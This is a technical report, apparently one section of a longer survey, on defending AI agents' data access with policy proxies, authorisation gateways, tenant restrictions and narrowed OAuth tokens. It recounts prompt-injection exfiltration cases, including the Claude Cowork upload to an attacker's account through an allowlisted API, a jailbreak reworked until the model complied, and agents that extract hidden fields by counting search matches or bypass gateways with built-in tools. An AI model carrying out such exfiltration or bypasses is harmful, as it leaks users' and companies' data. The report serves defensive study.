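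The proxy has to put the agent's whole query in brackets before adding its own condition. Suppose the agent asks for issues where "project is OPS or status is open". If the proxy appends "and project is ENG" without brackets, most query languages apply the "and" first, and the query returns every issue in OPS. If a connector cannot reliably do this bracketing in a service's query language, the design requires it to refuse the call.

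### The experiment

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of the proxy on simulated copies of Jira and of ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests. They wrote 71 tasks and ran each three times under each of 17 conditions, which gives the 3,621 trials. Each condition paired one of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) with one form of protection. In 20 of the tasks, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns.

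A trial counted as a failure if the logs recorded protected data reaching the model, an exact protected value appearing in the final answer, or a forbidden change taking effect in the simulated service. The experiment mainly compared agents whose prompt contained six rules for handling data against the same agents with the proxy added.

| Outcome, all four models | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and proxy |
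|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules made the agents reveal less in their answers but hardly changed what they read or did. This fits Wang and colleagues' replications of agent incidents, in which most of the harm remained after the prompt restated the rule. With the proxy, the logs recorded no exposure to the model and no forbidden change. The attacker caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs against agents with rules alone, and in 2 of 227 against agents behind the proxy.

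The researchers also tried using a second model to review each of the agent's messages before it reached the user. On Claude Sonnet, this left a failure rate of 58.6%, because the reviewer acted only after the agent had read the data or made the change.

The policy was supposed to leave the call unchanged in only five of the 71 tasks, which is not typical of office work, so the 57.6% failure rate without the proxy does not predict how often a company's own agents would fail. To keep groups of similar tasks from dominating the result, the researchers also compared each task with and without the proxy and gave each of 35 scenarios equal weight. By this measure, the proxy reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

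### Fewer finished tasks, more safe ones

With the proxy, the share of fulfilled tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the rate of safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points in the paired analysis. An AI judge marked a task as fulfilled if the agent did what the user had asked, even if the policy forbade it. A completion counted as safe and useful only if the agent did the allowed work without any failure and without hinting at a protected fact.

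Under the prompt rules alone, agents fulfilled 79.1% of tasks, but only 22.0% of trials were both safe and useful, so most of the finished work broke a safety condition. With the proxy, agents fulfilled only 60.9% of tasks, but nearly all the finished work was safe, and 58.9% of trials were both safe and useful. The raw gain of 36.9 points in safe and useful trials is larger than the paired figure of 21.8 points because some scenarios contain many more tasks than others, and the paired analysis counts each scenario once.

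The proxy was meant to stop much of the work that was lost. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or deferred, and no agent behind the proxy fulfilled any of them. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the proxy narrowed the exchange, and 90.0% of the five it left unaltered. Overall fulfilment was 60.9%, a fall of 18.2 points. The twelve blocked tasks account for at most 16.9 of those points, so the proxy must also have prevented a little of the work that the policy allowed. Five unaltered tasks are too few to show how often such a proxy would interfere with ordinary requests.

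The usefulness figures depend on AI judges, which are less reliable than logs. A second judge agreed with the first on fulfilment in 87.2% of trials. Using the second judge's ratings, the paired gain in safe and useful completion was 19.1 points.

### What leaked through the proxy

Across 1,065 trials with the full proxy, four final answers contained a protected email address that the proxy had removed. The agents had worked out the addresses from a person's visible name and the company's usual address format, in some cases while explaining why they would not disclose them. The proxy governs tool calls, so it could not stop an agent from writing a correct guess in its answer.

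In another trial, an agent could not read the email field but extracted information from it by searching and counting matches. It learned that two records had an address containing "@partner", then found one match each for "yara" and "singh". The simulated service ran each search on the real addresses, and the proxy returned the number of rows. The logs recorded no failure, because no protected value appeared anywhere. Millstone and colleagues suggest several defences, such as withholding small counts or limiting the number of queries, but they tested none of them. A ban on searching hidden fields would also disable legitimate rules that use those fields to select records.

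These leaks matter more because all four researchers worked at Redpanda, which sells the proxy as part of a product called the Agentic Data Plane. Three of them had presented that product at a workshop a few months earlier, in *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau, Rockwood and colleagues, 2026). In the same month as the experiment, Redpanda promised customers in *Agentic AI needs governance it can't ignore* (2026) that an agent "has no surface to negotiate with", but one agent in the experiment found such a surface when it searched a hidden field by counting rows.

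The company's researchers wrote the tasks, the policies and the simulated services, so they set the conditions under which the proxy would succeed. But they released the code and the transcripts, and they reported both leaks and a fault in their own simulation. They state that the results apply to the simplified prototype, not the commercial product. For instance, the prototype could hold a deferred call but could not send it after approval, so the experiment does not show that approved calls go out correctly.

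### No other route

The guarantee depends on complete mediation. Even behind Redpanda's proxy, the PocketOS agent could have used the token it found to call Railway directly.

*aiAuthZ*, the authorisation gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, focuses on this weakness. In tests with two agent programs, the model carried out the sensitive action with its built-in tools, without going through the gateway. The project offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest. A checking tool warns when built-in tools overlap with those behind the gateway. Network restrictions make the gateway the agent's only outbound route. A credential broker keeps every secret on the gateway's machine, so an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot authenticate unless it can reach another copy of the secret.

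Redpanda's proxy checks which agent is calling, while aiAuthZ checks which person the agent is working for. In aiAuthZ, each user signs every message with a secret key. The signature covers the text, the session, the time and a single-use number, and each tool call has to refer to the latest verified message. A web page cannot produce the owner's signature, even if it contains the sentence "the owner has approved this". The gateway then checks the user's role, the arguments of the call and a rate limit.

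The full gateway blocked all nine reconstructed incidents in the comparison, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner was allowed to use. Signatures do not help when the legitimate user asks the agent to read a page with hidden instructions, because the agent then acts with that user's authority. The limits on arguments are then the only remaining protection.

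Fifteen models faced eight attacks, and the fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test treated the caller as someone who was not allowed to use the dangerous tools, so the outcome followed directly from the policy, as the project's author acknowledges. In a simulated bank from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced task completion without an attack from 100% to 80%. Both models tested there had already resisted the attacks without any defence, so the gateway's main effect on this test was to reduce task completion.

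The gateway can only make yes-or-no decisions, so in the Jira example it could allow or refuse the listing but could not remove the API key from the response.

### A correct mapping

Redpanda's proxy also relies on the connector to translate each call correctly. If the connector leaves out an operation, the proxy has to deny it or leave it ungoverned. If the connector leaves out a response field, no rule can hide that field. Millstone and colleagues wrote their connectors by hand from the published interfaces of Jira and ServiceNow, which is harder for the thousands of tools available through MCP. They cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write that description and update it whenever the server changes.

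A correct translation does not help if the owner's policy is wrong. Software can check the rules for contradictions, but it cannot detect a field the owner meant to protect but forgot.

### A service that does what the request says

The proxy has no control over a request after sending it. For example, if the agent may change an issue's status but not its priority, the proxy can delete the priority field from the update before sending it. This is safe if the service leaves missing fields unchanged, but if the service treats a missing field as blank, the proxy's edit erases the priority. The proxy relies on the connector's description of how the service handles missing fields and does not verify it.

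The experiment contained an accidental failure of this kind. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated service could not handle the query with the proxy's added condition and fell back on a different query. In 65 of these trials, the service applied a broader filter than the proxy had sent. The proxy also filters responses, so it could still remove records it should not pass on. Excluding all 116 trials changed the reduction in failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Filtering the response cannot undo an update, however, because the service has already made the change by the time the response arrives.

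An owner would have more reason to trust a service if its code could be examined. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, addresses this problem. An agent knows a tool only by its description, which may be incomplete. In the paper's example, a tool that "writes content to file" also sends usage statistics over the network. The agent's owner often cannot check what a tool does, because the code may be private and may run on someone else's server.

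The proposed solution moves part of the control to the tool's side. The developer runs an analysis that lists every kind of effect the code can have, such as writing a file or opening a network connection, and wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox that takes its limits from the caller. The agent's program receives the list, decides whether to allow the call, and sends the limits with the call. Special hardware on the server must then prove that the running program is the one analysed, though the prototype assumes this proof and doesn't perform it.

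Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. One harmful version published a file with an API key to GitHub. Their combined method allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox around the whole tool server blocked only one harmful version, along with the harmless version of the same session. Three scenarios are too few to estimate how often the method would work, and the analysis covers only tools written in Rust.

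The method also needs the developer's cooperation at every stage, and it cannot analyze what a web service does when the tool calls it. It can show that a tool contacts a social network, but not whether the request reads a post or publishes one, because the code that determines the request's effect belongs to the network. The researchers therefore have to restrict such calls more than they would like. They suggest that web services could publish similar lists of effects or help enforce the caller's limits.

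## An approved address and the wrong account: the Claude Cowork file leak, January 2026

Redpanda's proxy works out what each request would do before letting it through. Many products that run agents use a simpler check, a domain allowlist. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, describes allowlists as the common way to limit an agent's connections. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could leak files without contacting any address outside its allowlist. The files could leak through Anthropic's own address, which was on the list.

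### What PromptArmor demonstrated

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January, at first only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Willison, 2026). The user picks a folder, and Cowork works on the files in it. In the first version, the agent ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer and could reach little else on the computer besides the chosen folder. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, which could send traffic only to domains on the approved list.

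PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days later. The researchers connected Cowork to a folder of property documents and gave it a Word file disguised as a guide to analysing them. Hidden text in the file contained a prompt injection and a key to a second Anthropic account, which stood in for the attacker's. When the researchers asked for an analysis, the agent used that key to upload a loan estimate to Anthropic's file storage without asking for approval. The estimate, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, then appeared in the second account. This demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in another test the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records in the same way.

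Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products*, published in late May, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The local control checked the request's destination, which was on the approved list because Cowork must call Anthropic's models to work. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't help, because the attacker supplied a different credential. A credential broker has the same gap, because it does not stop the agent from using a key that someone else provides.

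Once Anthropic's server accepted the upload, nothing could prevent the leak. Railway could restore PocketOS's data from a copy, but no provider can make a leaked file secret again. Anthropic could have deleted the file from the second account, but not any copy the attacker had already made.

### The warning in October 2025

Anthropic had received a report of this route eleven weeks before it launched Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in claude.ai, the company's chat service, where Claude can run code in a sandbox. *Claude Pirate*, his post on the blog Embrace The Red, points out that Anthropic's own API was the first entry on the sandbox's default list of allowed sites. The setting was named "Package managers only", which suggests that the sandbox can reach only sites that distribute software. Rehberger used a document with hidden instructions to get Claude to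 save a user's last conversation to a file and upload it to another account.

Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a matter of model safety. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic had reversed its position by 30 October, after Rehberger published the attack, and confirmed that such leaks were in scope. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account. PromptArmor says that Cowork inherited the fault, which Anthropic had not fixed when it released the product. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that by mid-January Anthropic was preparing changes to Cowork's virtual machine. The company's May article describes the leak under the heading "Risk we missed", although Anthropic had accepted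 a report of the same fault in October.

It makes little sense to treat the fault as a model safety problem, because the model cannot be relied on to refuse. In Rehberger's tests, Claude at first refused because it found a key in a document suspicious, but it complied after Rehberger reworked the document. Anthropic had a similar result in February 2026, when a researcher tricked an employee into giving its coding agent a prompt that looked routine but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model, such as a block on outbound traffic, would have stopped it. An allowlist blocks traffic to an attacker's address that is not on the list, but it does not block traffic to an attacker's account with a listed service.

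### One address, many accounts

Anthropic writes that each allowlist entry grants the agent every function available at that domain, though it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing Anthropic's API therefore meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. An owner usually wants a rule about accounts, such as "send our files only to our own storage", but a domain allowlist can only restrict which hosts the agent contacts.

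In the Cowork leak, the traffic went to an address the list allowed. *Tracekit Box* describes different weaknesses, which let traffic reach places the list was meant to exclude. For example, an agent can smuggle data out in the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses, or name one host when it opens an encrypted connection and another in the request inside.

Shared hosts are common on such lists. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, uses a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for the web version of Anthropic's coding agent. The list includes public registries run by GitHub and Amazon, where anyone can open an account and publish software. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, allows some agents to contact Slack and Telegram and says these agents cannot reach arbitrary webhook addresses (web addresses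 that accept automated messages). That is true of webhooks on other hosts, but Slack serves many companies' webhooks from the one address on the list.

An agent may leak data even when it uses the right account. *Aegis OS* (2026), a paper about a system for running coding agents, gives the example of a GitHub token that works only with GitHub's API. An agent can still use it to copy private code into a public gist, a short text page that GitHub hosts.

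### What a proxy must read to see the account

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a filter that doesn't decrypt it can read the host name but not the credential. Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* requires an administrator to route all traffic to Google through a proxy that decrypts it, and to install a certificate on every device so that the device trusts the proxy. This is risky because the proxy, and anyone who breaks into it, can then read passwords and private messages. Programs that accept only the service's genuine certificate also stop working.

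Decrypting a request also doesn't reveal whose account it uses. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, describes a proxy that decrypts each request and applies rules to its path and method as well as its host. Such a rule could have blocked uploads to Anthropic's file storage. But Rehberger's first idea was to send the stolen data to the attacker's account as ordinary messages, and Cowork has to send messages to work. To block only the messages going to the attacker's account, the proxy would have to identify the account behind each key, and usually only the service that issued a key can do that.

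Anthropic's fix avoids this problem by giving each virtual machine its own session token. A proxy inside the machine passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that token, so it doesn't need to identify the owner of any other key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material for the agent, because the machine's allowlist doesn't govern those servers' traffic.

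The check runs in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers could not have distinguished a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program, and the attacker's key was valid. The repair is simple because Cowork needs only one account on this service. An agent that works on GitHub for several clients would need a list of permitted credentials, and someone would have to keep it up to date. A proxy of this kind is also custom software that can fail. Anthropic reports that in the Cowork leak its standard isolation tools worked, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself failed.

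### Asking the service to refuse other accounts

The owner's proxy can identify where a request came from, and the service can identify which account its credential belongs to. Tenant restrictions use both pieces of information. A tenant is one customer's separate area on a shared service. The proxy adds a header, a labelled line of information, that lists the organisations the customer's users may connect to. The service looks up the account behind the credential and refuses the request if that account's organisation is not listed. The proxy still has to decrypt traffic to add the header, but it no longer has to interpret keys.

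Anthropic offers such a header for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, it covers API keys as well as sign-ins. It should therefore stop an upload like the one PromptArmor demonstrated, if the request passes through the company's proxy. But only organisations on Enterprise plans or with accounts on Anthropic's developer console can use it, which excludes individual subscribers like those who first received Cowork.

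Anthropic's documentation for government customers lists two further gaps. A request without the header is not restricted, so a laptop on a home network escapes the check unless the organisation forces its traffic through the proxy. The proxy must also replace any existing header of the same name. If it only adds its own, an agent could send a header naming the attacker's organisation, and some proxies would combine the two in a way that lets the request through. Ordinary traffic works either way, so an administrator may not notice the mistake without testing for it.

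GitHub has a similar header, but only for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts themselves. It blocks outside accounts' tokens in web and API requests. It cannot restrict SSH connections, so GitHub tells companies concerned about this gap to block SSH entirely. For developers who also need personal accounts for open-source work, GitHub suggests a separate network without the header. Any agent that can reach that network could use it to get around the restriction.

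Some providers' headers protect less against an attacker who supplies a ready-made key. According to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2*, a header added by a company's proxy protects only the sign-in step, which a program that already holds a token can skip. A Microsoft preview feature also checks access to data, and a company can enforce it on the Windows devices it manages. But it does not cover a token copied from a home computer and used with another company's app, such as Slack. Google warns that its header blocks sign-ins with other accounts but may not block anonymous access, and that it causes errors in shared mailboxes from domains not listed in the header.

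A provider can also give each customer a separate address. GitHub does this for customers who choose where it stores their data. Each customer's accounts are on its own subdomain, which can be added to an allowlist, so no header is needed to distinguish that customer's traffic.

### Checking where the data goes

A header that checks the credential cannot stop someone from using the company's own credential to send data to an outsider. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, describes how a developer could set up a bucket, or storage container, in a personal account that accepts uploads made with the employer's credentials. AWS therefore lets a company set a rule at the endpoint, a gateway through which its private network can reach AWS, that allows a request only if the credential and the bucket both belong to the company's organisation.

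Another AWS rule restricts the company's identities to the company's resources, and it applies on any network. But it has no effect on an attacker's key, because that key belongs to a different organisation. The endpoint rule would block requests made with that key, but only if they pass through the endpoint.

| Transfer that a domain allowlist permits | Whose credential | Where the data goes | Rule on the credential's owner | Rule on both owners |
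|---|---|---|---|---|
| File upload in the Cowork leak | The attacker's | The attacker's account | Refuses | Refuses |
| Upload to a personal bucket | The company's | A developer's own account | Allows | Refuses |
| Private code copied to a public gist | The company's | The company's account, where anyone can read it | Allows | Allows |

The owner needs a rule about the operation itself to stop the public gist, and a policy proxy like Redpanda's could apply one. Email raises the same problem, because an agent using the company's own mailbox can write to any outside address. A rule against sending anything to other people's accounts would make the mailbox useless for most work.

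The AWS rules also need exceptions. Amazon's machine-learning service reads models from buckets that Amazon owns, and a business partner may ask for files to be put in its own bucket. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* says that some AWS services also write data to buckets the customer doesn't own. An exception for a partner's bucket should name the partner's account as well as the bucket, because if the partner deletes the bucket, a stranger can create one with the same name. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes these rules as coarse-grained and tells customers to keep their finer permissions too.

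### Cowork since the repair

The repair closed the route through Anthropic's API, but Cowork has other routes out. According to Anthropic, as of late November 2026, an organisation's limits on outbound traffic do not apply to web search, web fetching, MCP servers or the extension that lets Claude use the Chrome browser. Some of these have other checks. For example, web fetching is limited to search results and addresses the user has shared, and members of an organisation must by default approve, for each task, any connected tool that can write data.

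Cowork can now also run on Anthropic's machines. When it does, requests from the agent's code don't pass through a company's network, so the company's proxy cannot add a tenant header to them.

Anthropic calls the remaining risk of prompt injection "non-zero" and tells users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. When Cowork launched, Willison objected that it was unfair to ask this of non-programmers. His objection is stronger now that Cowork is on every paid plan and Anthropic is making automatic approval the default for new tasks on its Team plans.

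## Permission passed from service to service: the Salesloft Drift token theft, August 2025

Many business applications, like Cowork when it runs on Anthropic's machines, send requests that never cross the customer's network. The customer once approves a connection between two online services, which then exchange data directly. In August 2025, an attacker used stolen tokens from one such connection to copy customer records and support tickets from many companies.

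The connection linked Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. The attacker had the chat agent's tokens and so did not need the agent itself, and no AI model made a bad choice.

### From a GitHub account to other companies' records

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posts security notices, traces the theft to March 2025. According to the security firm Mandiant, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, copied material from several repositories and added a guest user. The attacker then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

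The attacker's route from GitHub to AWS is less certain. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes this step to deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. Mandiant's closing summary fits that explanation, since it mentions stolen secrets and code. But CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained this step or how the attacker first got into GitHub.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the exports ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as AWS keys and passwords.

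The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed timeline of the theft of its data. The attacker logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and looking up the limits on API use. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the remaining logs. Customers sometimes paste keys into support cases when asking for help, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

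Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions only "a small number of customers". Both statements can be true because Salesforce has a great many customers and Google was counting possible victims. Neither statement gives a confirmed count of companies that lost data.

Several parties had to act before the stolen credentials stopped working:

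| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | All active tokens linking Drift to Salesforce |
| 28 August | Salesforce | The Drift connection itself, and later that day every Salesloft integration |
| 28 August (announced) | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, a link to customers' Google mail |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | The remaining affected OAuth tokens, by replacing the keys that identified Drift to other services |
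| No common date | Each customer | API keys that the customer had given to Drift |

Salesloft initially said that the incident did not affect customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that the attacker had also read mail in a very small number of Google accounts through Drift Email on 9 August. Salesforce restored its other Salesloft connections on 7 September but left Drift disabled.

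### What a customer hands over by clicking "allow"

The connection used OAuth, the standard for granting permissions to outside applications. For an integration like Drift's, the usual sequence is as follows:

1. An administrator at the customer clicks "connect" in Drift. Drift sends the administrator's browser to Salesforce with a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The administrator logs in at Salesforce and approves the request. This step is called consent.
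3. Salesforce sends the browser back to Drift with a code that works once.
4. Drift's server sends Salesforce the code, along with a secret that identifies Drift, and receives two tokens.
5. Drift attaches the access token to each request for data. This token usually expires after minutes or hours.
6. When it expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one, without asking the administrator again.

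The administrator's browser takes part in the first three steps. After that, every request travels from Drift's servers to Salesforce's. The refresh token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the consent is years old or the person who gave it has left the company.

None of the local controls from the earlier cases applies to steps 4 to 6. The attacker's requests went from rented servers to Salesforce, and the data went straight back, so a sandbox would have had nothing to contain and a proxy on the customer's network would have had no request to read. A credential broker could not have kept the token safe, because Salesforce issued it to Drift and Drift stored it. As SpecterOps put it, customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, though most probably thought of Drift as just an approved app.

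Customers could find traces of the theft in Salesforce's logs, but Cloudflare warns that traffic between two outside services can be hard to log. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after Cloudflare's data was stolen, and no one told Cloudflare until 23 August.

### The customer whose token did not work

The attacker also tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, an identity company that used Drift. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Salesforce refused the connection because Okta had limited its account to an approved list of network addresses. Okta wrote this rule, but only Salesforce could enforce it, because only Salesforce received the attacker's request.

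Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop about a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range of addresses. Other customers could have set a similar rule, since Salesloft states that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't set such limits because the work is manual and needs input from every vendor in the chain. Okta adds that many services don't offer the feature.

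The list of allowed addresses has to be precise. The attacker explored Cloudflare's account from an address at AWS, where Drift also ran, so a rule that admitted all of AWS would have let those requests through. Even a precise list would not stop an attacker who sent requests from inside Drift's own systems.

### Misusing authority without stealing it

The Drift attacker stole the tokens and used them elsewhere. An attacker can also get a credential's holder to misuse it, without stealing it. Norm Hardy described this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a commercial computer service.

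The service ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

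Hardy's compiler ran with permissions from both the system's operator and the user, and had no way to specify whose permission it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. If the compiler had required a capability for the output file, the user could not have given it one for the billing file.

An agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions is in the same position as the compiler. It holds its owner's authority, and text from someone else determines how it uses that authority. Measures against token theft don't help here, because the request comes from the right program, at the right address, with a valid token. A defence has to narrow what the token allows, or tie the token to the task the owner approved.

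### Five ways to narrow a delegation

*Short lifetimes* limit how long a stolen token works. Larsen and colleagues recommended shorter session timeouts in Salesforce for this reason. But The Hacker News reports that the attacker also had refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when old ones expire. The theft was also fast, and Cloudflare's export would have finished in less than a quarter of the lifetime of a 15-minute token.

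*Token exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardised as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another. An agent can ask to exchange the token it received from a user for one with fewer rights, then pass that to a sub-agent or another service, which never holds the original. The provider's authorisation server, which issues the tokens, decides whether to make the trade and what rights the new token carries, and the standard does not require it to carry fewer.

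OAuth scopes are usually short labels such as "read" or "payments". RFC 9396, from 2023, adds *detailed authorisation requests*, in which an application uses structured data to describe the action it wants, such as a payment of 40 euros to one named account. The user approves those details, and the token contains or points to them. This would suit a customer like PocketOS, whose Railway token had no limit on operations. But the provider has to define which details a request may contain, and its API has to check each action against the approved details.

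RFC 9449, also from 2023, defines a method for creating *tokens bound to their holder*, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The application creates a pair of keys and keeps one private, and the provider ties the token to the other. With each request, the application uses the private key to sign a statement of the HTTP method and web address it is using, and the provider checks the signature. Someone who has only the token cannot produce that statement.

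Okta, whose products support DPoP, writes that DPoP prevents the replay of stolen tokens, "the central issue in this supply chain attack". This is true if the attacker gets only the token. The Drift attacker was inside the environment that held the tokens and could have taken any private keys stored next to them. Keys locked in separate hardware would be harder to take, though an intruder might still get the hardware to sign requests during the break-in. DPoP's signature also does not cover the body of a request, so it does not show that the user approved the action.

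The last method lets the holder narrow a credential offline, without asking the provider for a new one. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced it in *Macaroons* (2014). A macaroon is a token to which anyone holding it can add a restriction, called a caveat. The provider starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and computes a signature

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

where HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. To add a caveat c₁, such as "read only", the holder uses the old signature as the key:

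t₁ = HMAC(t₀, c₁)

A second caveat c₂, such as "expires at 15:00", gives t₂ = HMAC(t₁, c₂). The holder passes on the identifier, both caveats and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. The recipient can add more caveats but cannot remove one, because nobody can compute t₁ from t₂. The provider knows K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every caveat holds. An agent could therefore restrict a sub-agent's token immediately. But the provider has to issue macaroons, and a caveat has no effect unless the provider's software can enforce it. A macaroon with no caveat about its holder is still a bearer token.

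| Method | What it stops | What the provider must do | Likely effect on the Drift theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | Use of an old token | Refuse expired tokens | Little, with refresh tokens stolen too |
| Token exchange | A broad token travelling down the chain | Issue the narrower token | None: Drift itself held the stolen tokens |
| Detailed authorisation | Actions outside the approved details | Define the details and enforce them | Less data lost, if Drift needed only some records |
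| Holder-bound token | Use of a token without its key | Check a signature on each request | Prevention, if the attacker could not take or use the keys |
| Macaroon | Use outside the added caveats | Issue it and check each caveat | Less data lost, if Drift kept only restricted copies |

All five need the provider, even macaroons, because the service that receives the request has to refuse whatever falls outside the restriction.

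### One chain from user to service

Suppose Dana, a support manager, asks an agent to report on a client called Acme. The agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent, which fetches Acme's open tickets from an online ticket service. If the service supports narrow tokens, the rights can shrink at each link:

| Link | Credential | Rights | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Her own login | Read, edit and export the tickets of 400 clients | One working day |
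| Agent | Token A, which Dana approved | Read Acme's tickets, all fields | One hour |
| Sub-agent | Token B, issued in exchange for A | Read the subject and status of Acme's open tickets | Five minutes |
| Service | None: it checks token B | Returns those two fields for those tickets | One response |

Write R for the rights at each link. The chain is safe to extend if

R(sub-agent) ⊆ R(agent) ⊆ R(Dana)

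so that nobody can pass on a right they don't have. The authorisation server has to refuse an exchange that would break this rule.

Token B can list Dana as the person it represents, the sub-agent as the current actor, and the agent as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, the service may consider the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request, but must treat earlier actors as information only. The token therefore provides a record for audits, but a service that follows the standard cannot refuse a request because an agent the service distrusts was an earlier actor.

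Someone who steals token B can read subject lines for five minutes, but not the text of the tickets, where Cloudflare's customers had pasted their keys. If a ticket contains hidden instructions to fetch another client's data, the service refuses the request. But token B offers no protection if the instructions tell the sub-agent to report that Acme has no problems, because the sub-agent needs no extra rights to write a false summary.

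Now suppose the service offers only one scope, "read everything this user can read". Tokens A and B then both cover all 400 clients. Dana's company could still limit the sub-agent with a policy proxy like Redpanda's, but only the proxy would enforce that limit. Anyone who stole token B and contacted the service directly, as the Drift attacker did, could read the tickets of all 400 clients.

### AID-Guard: one approval, at most one effect

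Even a narrow token usually allows an action more than once. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) tries to tie each approval to a single effect. In its example, a user approves one reimbursement email. A compromised agent might then change the recipient. Or the email service might send the message but its response might not reach the agent, which then tries again and sends a second email.

AID-Guard is a gateway that holds the credentials. The user first signs a list of exact effects, using a screen that the agent does not control. When the agent proposes an action, the gateway ties the proposal to one item on the list, reserves one use of that item and issues a single-use permission. The program that holds the credential then claims the permission. Just before it sends the request, it compares the request with the one the user approved. If the approval depended on something that could have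 changed, such as the version of a document, the provider has to check that it hasn't changed before carrying out the request.

If the response gets lost, the gateway counts the permission as used until it learns what happened. It allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that the first request had no effect and guarantees that it never will. Write E(r) for the set of effects charged to one reservation r. The central guarantee is

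|E(r)| ≤ 1

even if the gateway transfers the reservation to a replacement request. A second guarantee is that every effect goes back to an approval that was still active when the gateway authorised the request. The third covers the records, which must reveal tampering and must never treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened.

These guarantees hold only if every route to the protected effects passes through AID-Guard and the gateway, its database and its signing keys are secure. The prototype checked a list of 39 possible routes and related items, but it cannot find a route missing from the list. A Salesforce token held by Drift would be such a route for any customer that protected only its own agents.

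The provider also has to supply four things before AID-Guard will replace a request whose outcome is unclear:

- a stable identity for each request
- a way to cancel the request for good, even if it is still on its way
- a reliable answer on whether it took effect
- storage of that answer for as long as a retry is possible

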